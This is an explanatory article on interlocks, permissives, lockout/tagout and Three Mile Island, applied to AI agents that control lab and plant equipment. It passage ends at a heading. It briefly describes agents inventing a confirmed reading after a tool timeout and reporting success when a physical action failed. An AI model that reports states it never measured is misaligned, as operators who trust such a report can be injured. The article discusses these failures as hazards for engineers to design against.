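# Interlocks and pre-action state checks for AI agents operating physical equipment

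## How an agent's belief about equipment can differ from its real state

Interlocks and pre-action state checks prevent a machine from carrying out a dangerous action unless some physical condition holds. A microwave oven, for instance, will not heat with its door open. Engineers devised these safeguards for human operators and simple automatic controllers, both of which act on incomplete information. They now also matter for AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model (LLM) that choose their own next steps and carry them out through software. If that software connects to a pump or a robot arm, an agent's mistake about the state of the equipment can spill a chemical or injure someone.

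### What agents operate, and how

The clearest examples come from laboratories. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common software interface between agents and devices. Early users connected liquid handlers, plate readers, robotic arms, microscopes and the lasers of a quantum computer, and Doosan Robotics is testing the standard on its robotic arms. AutoLabs, described in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. Berkeley Lab first deployed its agent framework, Osprey, at a particle accelerator, and reports that other accelerators, fusion research facilities and observatories are adopting it. Chemical plants also use agents. Those in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms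 Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a vendor's press release from September 2026, detect problems and help staff resolve them, which is closer to advice than to control.

Systems also differ in how much the model does at the moment of action. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes a controller that returns a quantum computer's laser to its target frequency after a disturbance. Claude designed, wrote and tested the controller on live hardware, but it now runs as a fixed program with no language model in it. QuEra's separate procedure for tuning the laser still uses the model as it runs.

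When the model does stay in the loop, several links separate it from the machine. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines an LLM agent as a software component that processes textual data to control an automation module. The model receives only text and sometimes camera images. To get a reading, the agent calls a tool, a small program with a fixed name and fixed inputs. In MHS the basic commands are "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). The tool's output goes into the agent's context, the running record of instructions, readings and past commands from which the model produces its next step. If that step is a write command, driver software translates it for the device's controller, which then moves an actuator (the valve, motor or switch that does the physical work).

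In a plant, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that stores user-written instructions for logic, timing, counting, and handling inputs and outputs. A PLC might run an automatic car wash, for example, starting and stopping the brushes and jets in sequence. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the underlying control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, the controller calculates a response from the measurement and a target value, and an actuator carries it out. Each cycle lasts from milliseconds to minutes. An agent usually sits above this loop and receives only the values that its tools return.

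### Belief, and the devices that do not rely on it

The believed state is what the agent believes about the equipment, based on its readings, its memory and its own past commands. Similarly, a person may leave home sure that the oven is off when they remember only turning the knob. A pre-action state check compares the equipment's measured state with the state an action requires, just before the action.

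An interlock goes further and makes the action impossible unless a stated physical condition holds. The US federal standard in eCFR's *Microwave ovens* requires every oven to have at least two interlocks that stop it from generating microwaves whenever someone could reach inside. No single component failure may disable them all. In case a required interlock fails anyway, the standard also requires a monitor that disables the oven until it is repaired.

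A permissive is a condition that must be confirmed true before an action may start. Automation Forum, a trade site, gives the examples of a motor that will not start and a valve that will not open until all the process conditions are met. Cars also have a permissive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), with a few exceptions, the starter must not work while the transmission is in a forward or reverse drive position, so the driver has to start the car in park or neutral. According to DOT, the US transport department, the rule is meant to prevent injuries and deaths from unexpected vehicle motion. The permissive applies only to starting the engine, so the driver can then shift into drive without stalling it.

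A trip automatically moves equipment to a safe state when a measured limit is crossed during operation, as when a household circuit breaker cuts the current to an overloaded circuit. HSE's *Control systems*, a piece of British regulatory guidance, treats detecting the onset of a hazard and ending it automatically as a separate function from preventing control actions that might start one. Trade usage is looser. Inst Tools, another trade site, describes an interlock as essentially a self-resetting trip and says that interlocks do not normally count as safety related, so the word "interlock" on a plant drawing does not establish how strong the safeguard is.

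Fail-safe describes a design in which loss of power, signal or data leads to the safer state. In a lift, springs clamp the brake and electricity holds it open, so a power cut stops the car. The last and most demanding term, independent check, means a check whose sensor, logic and means of blocking an action share no likely cause of failure with the agent. An electric water heater approaches this with a high-temperature cut-out, which disconnects the heating element if the ordinary thermostat sticks on. Process plants often apply the same idea to their safety shutdown systems. NIST explains that engineers separate these systems from normal control so that a failure in normal control does not impair them.

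### Six ways to be wrong about one valve

Suppose an agent runs a 1,000-litre vessel and is about to open the feed valve to add 600 litres. The step is safe if the vessel holds less than 400 litres and its drain valve is shut. The agent believes the vessel holds 300 litres and the drain valve is shut. This belief could be false in at least six ways.

The reading may be stale. In one example system in the NIST guide, the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. If a second line is filling the vessel at 10 litres a second, the level rises by 50 litres between 5-second polls and by 600 litres between 60-second polls, so when the agent's reading is 300 litres, the actual level could be almost 900. The agent can add further delay by using an old reading from its context, where a figure from twenty minutes ago looks the same as a current one unless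 the tool attaches a time. Scripts make this worse. MHS lets an agent chain commands into code files that run without reasoning at each step, and if a script doesn't include a state check, its commands are based on the equipment's state when the agent wrote it.

The agent may also mistake a command for its result. Suppose it ordered the drain valve to close and the tool returned "OK". This command acknowledgement shows only that the order was sent or received, not that the valve closed. If the valve has jammed half open, the feed will run straight through the vessel and out. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a robot, whose gripper closes on empty air when sent to pick up a cup, leaving the cup on the table. The motion controller still records a completed trajectory, the predictive model records a match between its forecast and the observation, and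 the planner reports that every tool call returned without error. Human operators made the same mistake at Three Mile Island in 1979, misled by a relief valve light.

A faulty sensor gives the agent a false belief even when the reading is current and comes from the right sensor. If the float in the level gauge sticks at 300 litres, the gauge keeps reading 300 while the vessel fills. A healthy sensor can also mislead if its signal is the same in a good state and a bad one. QuEra reports that its laser can settle at the wrong wavelength after a disturbance while "looking locked". The laser's controller therefore reports success only when the lock signal is present and a separate measurement of absolute wavelength matches the target. In 700 timed trials, the controller recovered the laser 695 times and correctly did not report success in the other five.

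The agent may read the wrong device. Control software identifies each signal by a tag, a short name such as LT-101 for a level transmitter, and a similar tag such as LT-110 may belong to the vessel next door. The assistant in NVIDIA's *AI Copilot Keeps Berkeley’s X-Ray Particle Accelerator on Track* works with a database of more than 230,000 process variables, many of which could have nearly identical names. The agent can just as easily confuse tags when it sends a command, checking the right vessel and then opening its neighbour's valve.

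Someone may change the equipment after the agent checks it, without the agent being notified. For example, a technician might open the drain by hand to take a sample just after the agent's reading. The earliest robot deaths followed this pattern. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts how Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack in 1979 to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a problem. One of the system's one-ton transfer vehicles was still active, and its arm crushed him from behind.

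Finally, the model may invent the value. For example, the level tool times out, but the model still writes "level confirmed at 300 litres" in its progress summary. The summary stays in the context, so the model relies on that figure in later steps as it would on a real reading. This failure is specific to generative models. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Ransalu Senanayake, who runs a robotics laboratory at Arizona State University, says all large language models are vulnerable to hallucination, which means producing plausible but false content.

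### What a second look can catch

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to double-check before it opens the valve. The agent may then only re-read its own record, or it may take a fresh reading by the same route as before, and the value of the check depends on which it does.

| What went wrong | Re-reading its own record | Fresh reading by the same route |
|---|---|---|
| Stale reading | Helps if the record carries times | Helps, until the state changes again |
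| Command taken as result | No help: the "OK" is still there | Helps only if the signal comes from the valve itself |
| Faulty sensor | Helps only if other readings conflict with it | No help: the same false value returns |
| Wrong device or tag | Helps if the record includes a tag list | No help: the same wrong tag answers |
| Change by someone else | No help | Helps, until the next change |
| Invented value | Often helps: no tool output matches it | Helps |

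When an agent re-reads its own record, it is best at catching errors that arose there, such as a number with no reading behind it. It can miss a physical failure because an execution trace can end normally even though the physical goal was never met, which Liu and colleagues call "systematic self-deception." Asking the model the same question twice adds little. Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at the test-equipment company Keysight, told Semiconductor Engineering that the same prompt often does not give exactly the same output. Conflicting answers are therefore a reason to stop, but agreement is no evidence of the equipment's real state, since both answers may rest on the same bad reading.

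More reasoning also does not give an agent physical knowledge it lacks. During Genentech's trial of MHS, bubbles in a protein solution caused an error. Claude retried the operation in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an elmerdata.ai blog post based on the partners' published reports. Anthropic confirms that researchers had to guide Claude to see the foaming as a physical failure rather than a software bug.

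A fresh reading is better evidence, but it can become outdated during the check-to-action gap, the time between confirming a state and acting on it. With the second line still running at 10 litres a second, a vessel that correctly reads 300 litres will hold 420 if the agent takes 12 seconds to reason and send its command, leaving too little room for the charge. The double-check also depends on the model choosing to do it. If the model skips it or misjudges the result, the valve still opens.

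### Three questions for any safeguard

Three questions help show how much a safeguard depends on the belief of whoever is acting: where the evidence of the equipment's state comes from, what decides whether the action can proceed, and what can physically block it. They apply equally to a padlock on a power switch and to a rule monitor on a robot.

An agent told to double-check still relies on its own tools and judgment, and nothing blocks the valve if it is wrong. A float switch at the 950-litre mark, separate from the level gauge, can be wired into the circuit that holds the feed valve open. When liquid lifts the float, the switch breaks the circuit and a spring shuts the valve. This shutoff does not depend on the agent, so a stale reading, a wrong level tag or an invented number can no longer overfill the vessel through that valve. The float switch does not detect a jammed drain, which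 would need a separate switch on the drain valve's stem.

Designers can easily ensure that an interlock is able to stop a machine but neglect the evidence it relies on. Posch describes a safety fence at a Japanese plant that disconnected a robot's power when someone unhooked it. In 1981 a maintenance worker, Kenji Urada, climbed over the fence instead and accidentally activated the robot, whose arm killed him. The fence could stop the robot, but it relied on the state of a hook as a proxy for whether anyone was inside.

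Current agent interfaces have the same problem. QuEra states that MHS enforces bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. But checking a commanded value against a bound doesn't require measuring the equipment. A driver can reject a temperature setting of 400 degrees as out of range and still pass a valid command to open the feed valve of a vessel that is already full.

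## Lockout/tagout: proving that a machine is dead before touching it

Lockout/tagout is the procedure for keeping a machine cut off from its energy while someone repairs, cleans or unjams it. A worker switches off the supply, padlocks the switch in the off position, keeps the key, and then tries to start the machine to confirm that it is dead. People do a rough version at home when they switch off a circuit at the fuse box and try the light switch before changing a light fitting.

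US law requires lockout/tagout. In 1989, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued 29 CFR 1910.147, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*. The standard applies when an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could hurt someone servicing a machine.

Employers often break the rule. It was the third most cited US workplace safety standard in fiscal 2026, with 1,863 violations in a preliminary count, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Beyond the Rankings* (2026). The final count for fiscal 2025 was 2,562, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025* (2026). These figures do not establish an improvement, because a preliminary count is not comparable with a final one. They also measure violations that inspectors found, not injuries. Deaths continue, and state investigators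 found lockout/tagout failures and inadequate machine guarding in the paper mill death described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Report Details Fatal Paper Mill Machine Accident* (2026).

### Six steps in a fixed order

Suppose the 1,000-litre vessel from the earlier example has a motor-driven stirrer that has jammed, and a technician has to reach inside to free it. The rule sets out six steps for the technician to complete, in order, before starting work.

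The first step is preparation. The technician must know what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much there is, and how to control it. Here that includes the electricity supplying the motor and the liquid behind the feed valve. The employer's written procedure should identify these sources, so missing paperwork matters. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) attributes more than 70% of lockout violations to missing paperwork rather than missing locks, although the article appears to come from a vendor.

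The next step is to shut the machine down in an orderly way with its normal controls, so that stopping it does not create a new hazard. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), a manual for its inspectors, describes a worker at a Colorado landfill who skipped this step and the ones after it. Cardboard had jammed above a compactor, and he rode the conveyor up to clear it while the machine was still on. He fell into the hopper, the automatic controls started the compacting cycle, and he bled to death.

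In the third step, isolation, the technician opens the motor's disconnect switch and closes a hand valve on the feed line. Both are energy isolating devices, which are mechanical devices that physically block energy. In the fourth step, the technician fits a lock to each one to hold it in the safe position. Each lock must identify the person who fitted it and be strong enough that removing it without the key takes a tool such as bolt cutters.

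Isolation stops new energy from arriving but does not remove energy already in the machine. The fifth step is to release or restrain what remains, such as charge in a capacitor, tension in a spring, pressure in a pipe or the weight of a raised part. This step depends heavily on good preparation. In 2001, workers at a steel plant in Chesterton, Indiana, flushed a gas line with nitrogen before a repair. They did not know that a 300-foot section sat three feet lower than the rest and still held a mixture of peroxide and alcohol. When they sent steam through the line, the mixture decomposed and burst the pipe, and the fire that followed killed two people. OSHA cites the US Chemical Safety Board's finding that the accident would probably not have happened if the procedures had called for checking the pipe drawings and walking the whole line.

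The sixth step is verification. The technician must confirm that the machine is isolated and de-energized before touching it.

### Why a stop button does not isolate a motor

OSHA counts manually operated circuit breakers, disconnect switches, line valves and blocks as energy isolating devices. Push buttons, selector switches and other "control circuit type devices" do not count, even if someone locks them.

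The power circuit carries the current that turns the motor. A separate control circuit runs from the start and stop buttons to a contactor, an electrically operated switch in the power circuit. Pressing "stop" opens the contactor, but the supply stays live up to its contacts, so anything that closes them starts the motor.

OSHA lists seven ways a machine can receive power while a lock is on the button. A colleague can close the contactor by hand inside its cabinet. The button can malfunction, or ice, grease or dirt can jam it in the closed position. The contactor can fail, for example when the high current from a jammed machine welds the contacts together, which is particularly dangerous for someone clearing the jam. The remaining three are stray electrical connections: a loose wire touching its metal conduit, two worn wires shorting together, or water or metal particles bridging the circuit.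 An open disconnect switch protects against all seven because it cuts the power circuit itself.

Many interlocks have the same weakness. A switch that stops a motor when someone opens a guard usually works through the control circuit. OSHA's *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), part of its electrical rules, forbids using electrical interlocks as a substitute for lockout. The float switch described earlier helps keep the vessel from overfilling, but it would not be enough to protect a technician working inside the feed pipe.

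Even a mechanical device may isolate poorly. A check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction, can open and close by itself as line pressure changes, or stick open and leak. OSHA therefore tells inspectors not to assume that every line valve is an adequate isolating device.

### Testing that the machine is dead

Workers usually test that a machine is dead by trying to start it. In OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, a sample for employers to adapt, the worker first checks that nobody is exposed, then presses the start button or operates the other normal controls. The worker must then return the controls to neutral or "off", because a switch left "on" may start the machine as soon as someone restores the power.

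A death at a concrete pipe factory in Tennessee shows why the order matters. Workers were supposed to shut off a mixer at a breaker panel about 35 feet away, push the mixer's toggle switch to check that it was dead, and then climb in to clean it. According to investigators, the operator switched off the breaker without locking it and went to make a telephone call. A labourer who didn't know this went to the breaker to switch the mixer off and instead switched it on. He climbed in without trying the toggle. When the operator came back and pushed the toggle to test the mixer, it started with the labourer inside. Both men thought the breaker was off. A lock would have prevented the labourer from moving the breaker, and checking for people inside the mixer would have stopped the operator from running the test.

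OSHA holds that, in most cases, workers can confirm that isolation worked only by using a test instrument or deliberately trying to start the machine, not by looking at the switch. In 2003 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals against OSHA citations, threw out a citation against Interstate Brands over a machine with no on/off switch. The commission found that OSHA had not shown visual checks to be inadequate for that machine. OSHA treats the decision as applying only to the facts of that case.

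A failed start is weaker evidence that a machine is dead when the work is electrical. One broken connection can stop a motor while other parts of the circuit remain live, and electricity can feed back from the load side. OSHA therefore requires a qualified person both to try the controls and to test the parts that workers could touch for voltage.

A broken meter can read zero on a live wire. Above 600 volts, OSHA therefore requires a check that the meter works immediately before and immediately after the test. Electricians call this live-dead-live testing. They measure a source known to be live, then the circuit that should be dead, then the live source again. The first measurement shows that the meter can detect voltage, and the last shows that it did not fail in between. NFPA 70E, a US electrical safety standard, has required the check at 50 volts or more since its 2009 edition, according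 to Reliable Plant, a maintenance publication. The check resembles a proof test, which looks for hidden faults in a safeguard, but electricians do it every time they rely on the meter.

One test is sometimes not enough, because energy can build up again. Suppose the technician drains a pipe to zero pressure, but the closed valve upstream leaks enough to raise the pressure by 0.02 bar a minute. After two hours the pressure is 2.4 bar, although the original reading was correct and nobody has touched the lock. The check-to-action gap here lasts for the whole job. Where energy could reach a hazardous level again, OSHA requires verification to continue until the work ends or that possibility no longer exists. This can mean leaving an alarm in place that sounds as pressure rises or flammable gas accumulates.

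### Tags, locks and groups of workers

A tag is a label with a warning such as "Do Not Operate", fixed to an isolating device. Employers may use tags alone if the device cannot take a lock. If it can, they must use a lock unless they can demonstrate that their tagging system is equally safe.

OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". A tag doesn't physically stop anyone from operating a switch, so it works only if everyone who might operate the switch sees it, understands it and obeys it. At a West Virginia power plant, an electrician was wiping down switchgear whose circuit breaker was off and tagged but not locked, as the plant's procedures allowed. Plant staff turned the power back on without telling the crew, and the electrician died after touching two 6,900-volt terminals.

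OSHA still accepts that a well-run tagging system can protect people adequately. But when an employer tags a device that could be locked, the system needs at least one further measure, such as removing a fuse or a valve handle. That way, a lost or ignored tag does not immediately expose anyone to danger.

When several people work on one machine, each needs a personal lock, and a verbal headcount is not a substitute. In a common arrangement, a worker locks every isolating device and puts the keys in a lockbox, and then everyone on the job fits their own padlock to the box. Nobody can get the keys out until the last person has removed their lock. OSHA originally proposed requiring only one primary lock for the group, but it added personal locks so that workers would not have to rely entirely on other people, and so that everyone could see from any remaining lock that someone was still at work.

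Each worker also has a right to verify the isolation. On complex jobs, one designated person may test it for a group, but must tell the others that they can check it themselves and must let them do so. They make this check after fitting their own locks to the lockbox and before starting work. Workers arriving for a new shift must get the same chance, rather than having to rely on the previous shift's assurances.

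Before restarting a machine, OSHA's rule requires workers to inspect it for stray tools and missing parts, make sure everyone is clear, remove their own locks, and then notify the people who use the machine. An employer may remove an absent worker's lock only after confirming that the person is off site and making all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the person knows about the removal before returning to work. If a repair needs a brief test under power, the crew clears the machine, removes the locks, runs the test, and repeats the full isolation before anyone goes back in.

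### The dispute over control circuits

Some tasks are difficult or impossible with the power off, so ANSI/ASSP Z244.1-2016, a voluntary US standard, permits alternatives to lockout. Its annex on the semiconductor industry allows "robust circuit control designs" where a task can't be completed under isolation, according to *OSHA requests information on possible updates to the lockout tagout standard* (2019) by ASSP, the safety professionals' society behind the standard.

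OSHA has accepted a few such designs. In 1998 it judged a fail-safe disconnect system at Procter & Gamble equivalent to an energy isolating device, after a failure analysis concluded that the system reliably kept power from the machines. It also accepts certain monitored power systems in car factories, but only for minor servicing during production. In May 2019 it issued a request for information, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)*, in which it asked when control-circuit devices could be safe and how the rule should deal with robots. OSHA suggested in the request, as quoted by the trade magazine Safety+Health, that these devices may sometimes be "at least as safe" as isolating devices.

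The case against a general exemption comes largely from OSHA's earlier work. In the 2008 manual, the agency objected that the 2003 edition of Z244.1 let employers choose alternatives that might offer less protection where federal rules require lockout or guards. Its approval of the Procter & Gamble system covered only that system, used within its design limits. Other employers had to apply for a variance, an individual exemption.

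Both sides can be right about different equipment. A good modern circuit can detect several of the seven faults, including welded contacts, and the Procter & Gamble case suggests that careful analysis can establish equivalence. But a general rule must also cover circuits that are badly designed or no longer maintained. A technician can see a padlock on a disconnect and test on the spot whether the machine is de-energized, but cannot repeat the engineering analysis needed to show that a control system is reliable. A fair exemption would therefore need to specify who does that analysis and who checks that it still holds.

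OSHA now favours changing the rule. The federal regulatory agenda issued on July 3, 2026 scheduled a proposed rule for November. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), the proposal will probably include computer-based controls. In the agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, OSHA classes the proposal as deregulatory and argues that the current rule "significantly and unjustifiably impedes technological innovation". The entry lists the risks, costs and benefits as still under development. OSHA does not appear to have published the proposal by early December 2026, and the 1989 exclusion remains in force.

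### When an AI agent can start the machine

Suppose an AI agent runs batches in the vessel and can start the stirrer. Before reaching inside, the technician marks the stirrer "do not run" in the plant software. This flag is a tag, so it protects the technician only if every person and program able to start the stirrer reads and obeys it. The agent might lose the flag from its context or look up the wrong device, and a script written before the repair may never check it.

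At a hospital laundry, a worker propped open the door of an automated dryer and climbed in to clean it without locking out the power. The open door turned on an error light on the control panel, indicating that the dryer was out of service. A coworker misread the light and restarted the system. A 200-pound load of wet laundry knocked out the prop and trapped the worker inside, and the drying cycle began. He died of burns and head injuries.

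A stronger flag would make the stirrer's driver software reject start commands whatever the agent believed. That would stop many of the agent's mistakes, but it is still a software control that leaves the motor connected to its power supply.

| What happens during the repair | "Do not run" flag read by the agent | Start command blocked in the driver | Locked disconnect switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent forgets or misreads the flag | Stirrer may start | Stays off | Stays off |
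| Another program bypasses the driver | May start | May start | Stays off |
| Someone presses the local start button | May start | May start | Stays off |
| A short circuit closes the contactor | May start | May start | Stays off |

The lock protects the technician only if it is on the right switch, so the try-start test still matters. But if the technician asks the agent to start the stirrer and the agent refuses because of the software flag, the blades will stay still even if the lock is on the wrong switch. With the locks on and everyone clear, the technician should lift any software block that would interfere with the test, then use a start control that would normally work. Lifting the block is a bypass, so someone must be responsible for restoring it.

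The agent also needs to cancel the test command. If the start command fails, the agent may retry it or leave it in a queue, and the stirrer could then start as soon as power returns, just as it could if someone had left its switch on.

The technician must hold the key, because the technician is the one who gets hurt if the stirrer moves. The agent must not be able to release the lock, and neither should a supervisor relying on the agent's report that the job is finished. An electronic lock that opens on a network command would fail this requirement if the agent, or another program acting for it, could send the command. If OSHA eventually accepts computer-based controls in place of isolation, who can write to those controls will matter as much as who holds the key today.

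The agent can still stop the stirrer in an orderly way, retrieve the written procedure and notify operators. After the repair, it should take fresh readings before resuming the batch, since the technician may have drained the vessel or moved a valve.

Lockout helps much less with the agent's everyday work. OSHA's rule mostly excludes normal production. It applies to servicing during production only if a worker has to bypass a guard or put part of their body in a danger zone, and even then it exempts routine minor adjustments that have other effective protection. When the agent adds 600 litres to the vessel, nobody is inside, and the feed valve has to open, so locking it shut would prevent the batch. The agent instead needs a way to confirm, while the plant is running, that the drain valve has actually closed.

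## Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command and not the valve

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania believed for more than two hours that an open valve was closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the reactor's core overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny of Dartmouth College, estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It put the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $1.86 billion, assuming the owners could repair the plant.

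### The valve and its light

The reactor heated water under high pressure. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top opened if the pressure rose too far. At 4:00 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The generators then removed less heat from the reactor water, which expanded and raised the pressure. At 2,255 pounds per square inch (about 155 bar), the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds and the pressure fell. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

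Electric power opened the valve, and cutting that power should have let it close. A light on the control panel showed that the power had gone off. According to the President's Commission, this meant only that the plant had sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

The operators could have stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a backup in the same line, but they didn't close it until 6:22 a.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of water escaped, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity. Some of it left through a separate drain line, which the operators were using because they thought the system was too full.

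### The evidence that contradicted the light

One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the pipe leading away from the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). But this valve or another had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered ordinary readings of about 198°F and a few just over 200°F. On the morning of the accident he saw about 230°F, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). Zewe attributed the high reading to residual heat, because the valve had recently opened and the pipe would take time to cool. That was a reasonable first guess, and he could have tested it by checking whether the temperature dropped steadily, as it should have if the valve was shut.

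The leak had also made the procedures hard to follow. The pipe was normally almost 70°F above the lower limit, so an operator who obeyed that limit would have closed the block valve on an ordinary day. People learn to ignore a warning that is usually present, so the measurement had lost much of its value before the accident began.

Pressure in the cooling system kept falling, which also pointed to a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, because pressure is difficult to control once it is full, and they took the high level as proof that the system had plenty of water. But about five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water from the reactor into the pressurizer. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45 a.m.,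 later testified that he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low.

Water was also collecting in the sump, the low point of the building around the reactor, and an alarm signalled a high level there at 4:11 a.m. When a colleague reported more than six feet of water, the operator Edward Frederick confirmed this on the control room computer. He did not know where the water came from and worried that it might be radioactive, so he recommended switching off the pumps that were moving it to another building. This was sensible, but it left the source of the water unexplained.

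A stuck relief valve would have explained the hot pipe, the falling pressure and the flooded sump, but the operators dealt with each one separately. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the control room, and the printer that logged them was running over an hour and a half late. The President's Commission also found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

The operators could have tested the light without better instruments by closing the block valve and watching the pressure. When they finally closed it, the pressure began to rise. Accounts differ on why they closed it. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and another time that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try.

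### Display or training?

Other investigations blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not consider their mistake a fundamental cause. It judged their training "greatly deficient" and the relevant procedures confusing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, ordered a separate inquiry under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. That inquiry also found that the operators had erred, partly because of misleading instruments, poor control room design and inadequate training.

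The industry had already had a warning in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so nothing serious followed. In a memorandum written 13 months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions resulted.

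The display misled the operators, and their training and procedures made it hard for them to recognize the mistake. A better light would probably have shortened the accident, but the case does not show that it would have been enough. The President's Commission concluded that the fundamental problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". It included the manufacturer, the plant's managers and the regulator among those people, as well as the operators.

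The emergency cooling pumps started automatically when the measured pressure dropped, regardless of what anyone in the control room believed about the valve. Within minutes the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they thought the system was nearly full. The President's Commission found that leaving the flow alone would have prevented the core damage even with the relief valve stuck open. A permissive that let operators reduce the flow only once the pressure had recovered would have blocked this mistake. It would also have risked false blocks, since a faulty pressure gauge could have kept the pumps running into a system that really was full.

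### What the regulator required afterwards

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary 28 Mar 79* lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes and states that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called on all plants with operating licences, and all applicants for them, to show in the control room the position of their relief and safety valves, according to its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. Plants could use either a reliable valve position detector or a reliable indication of flow in the pipe beyond the valve.

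Plants also needed a rule for when the new indicator broke. At one US plant, the operating limits gave staff 48 hours to restore a failed relief valve indicator. If they could not, they had to shut the block valve. The procedure follows fail-safe reasoning, in that operators who cannot tell whether the relief valve is closed close the line with another valve.

### Four grades of feedback

Feedback about a valve comes in four grades, depending on where the measurement falls in the chain from command to result. Suppose an electric motor turns the drain valve on the 1,000-litre vessel from the earlier example, and the agent has ordered the valve to close.

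| Grade of feedback | Evidence that the drain is shut | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Command sent | The driver returns "OK" | Cut wire, dead motor, jammed valve |
| Actuator energised | The motor draws current | Broken coupling, valve jammed on debris |
| Position measured | A switch on the valve's stem registers "closed" | Faulty switch, stem broken below the switch, worn seal |
| Effect measured | The drain line carries no flow, or the vessel's level holds steady | Faulty meter, or a second flow that hides the leak |

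The Three Mile Island light belongs somewhere in the top two rows. It showed whether the valve had electric power. The valve was designed to close when its power was cut, so cutting the power was nearly the same as sending the command to close. Neither the power nor the command could show that the valve had stuck.

A working position switch would have revealed the stuck-open relief valve. NRC (1986), in technical guidance, judged that the chance of a remote indicator disagreeing with the real valve should be small, partly because an engineering code required someone to observe such valves at least once every two years to confirm that the indicator was accurate. A switch that failed the day after one of these observations could mislead operators for almost two years if nothing else exposed the fault. Even an accurate indicator helps only if someone reads it. During the same accident, two lights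 correctly showed that valves in the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, nobody knows why the operators missed the other, and about eight minutes passed before anyone opened the valves.

Measuring the effect gives stronger evidence because it bears directly on whether fluid is getting through, which is what the operators care about. If the pipe beyond the valve is demonstrably dry, no fluid is getting through, even if the stem is broken, the seal is worn or the position switch is faulty. After the accident, EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, evaluated one such method. Technicians attach a microphone-like sensor to the outside of the valve or its pipe to pick up the noise of steam rushing through, which is far louder than the background noise of a tightly shut valve.

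The measured effect has to differ clearly between an open valve and a closed one. Pressurizer level was unsuitable because it rose while the system was losing water. Pipe temperature would have worked if the valve hadn't been leaking, but the leak made the normal reading close to the one that indicated an open valve. A sensor that measures an effect can also fail like any other, as a level gauge did when it stuck before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

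Effects can also take time to appear. Suppose the vessel's level gauge can reliably detect a change of 10 litres. If the drain has jammed partly open and leaks 1 litre a second, the agent must wait 10 seconds to see the level fall. If a worn seal leaks 0.05 litres a second, it must wait 200 seconds. The wait is the smallest change the gauge can detect divided by the leak rate. All the feed lines must stay shut during the test, because liquid arriving as fast as it leaks out would hide the leak. The vessel must also contain some liquid, since the level in an empty one stays at zero whether the drain is open or not.

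If the wait is too long, a designer can use the position switch as the permissive for opening the feed valve, then keep checking the level and trip the feed if the vessel fills more slowly than it should. This is faster but risks losing a little liquid. For a toxic liquid, it would be better to wait, or to fit a flow sensor in the drain line that responds sooner.

### When a tool call returns "success"

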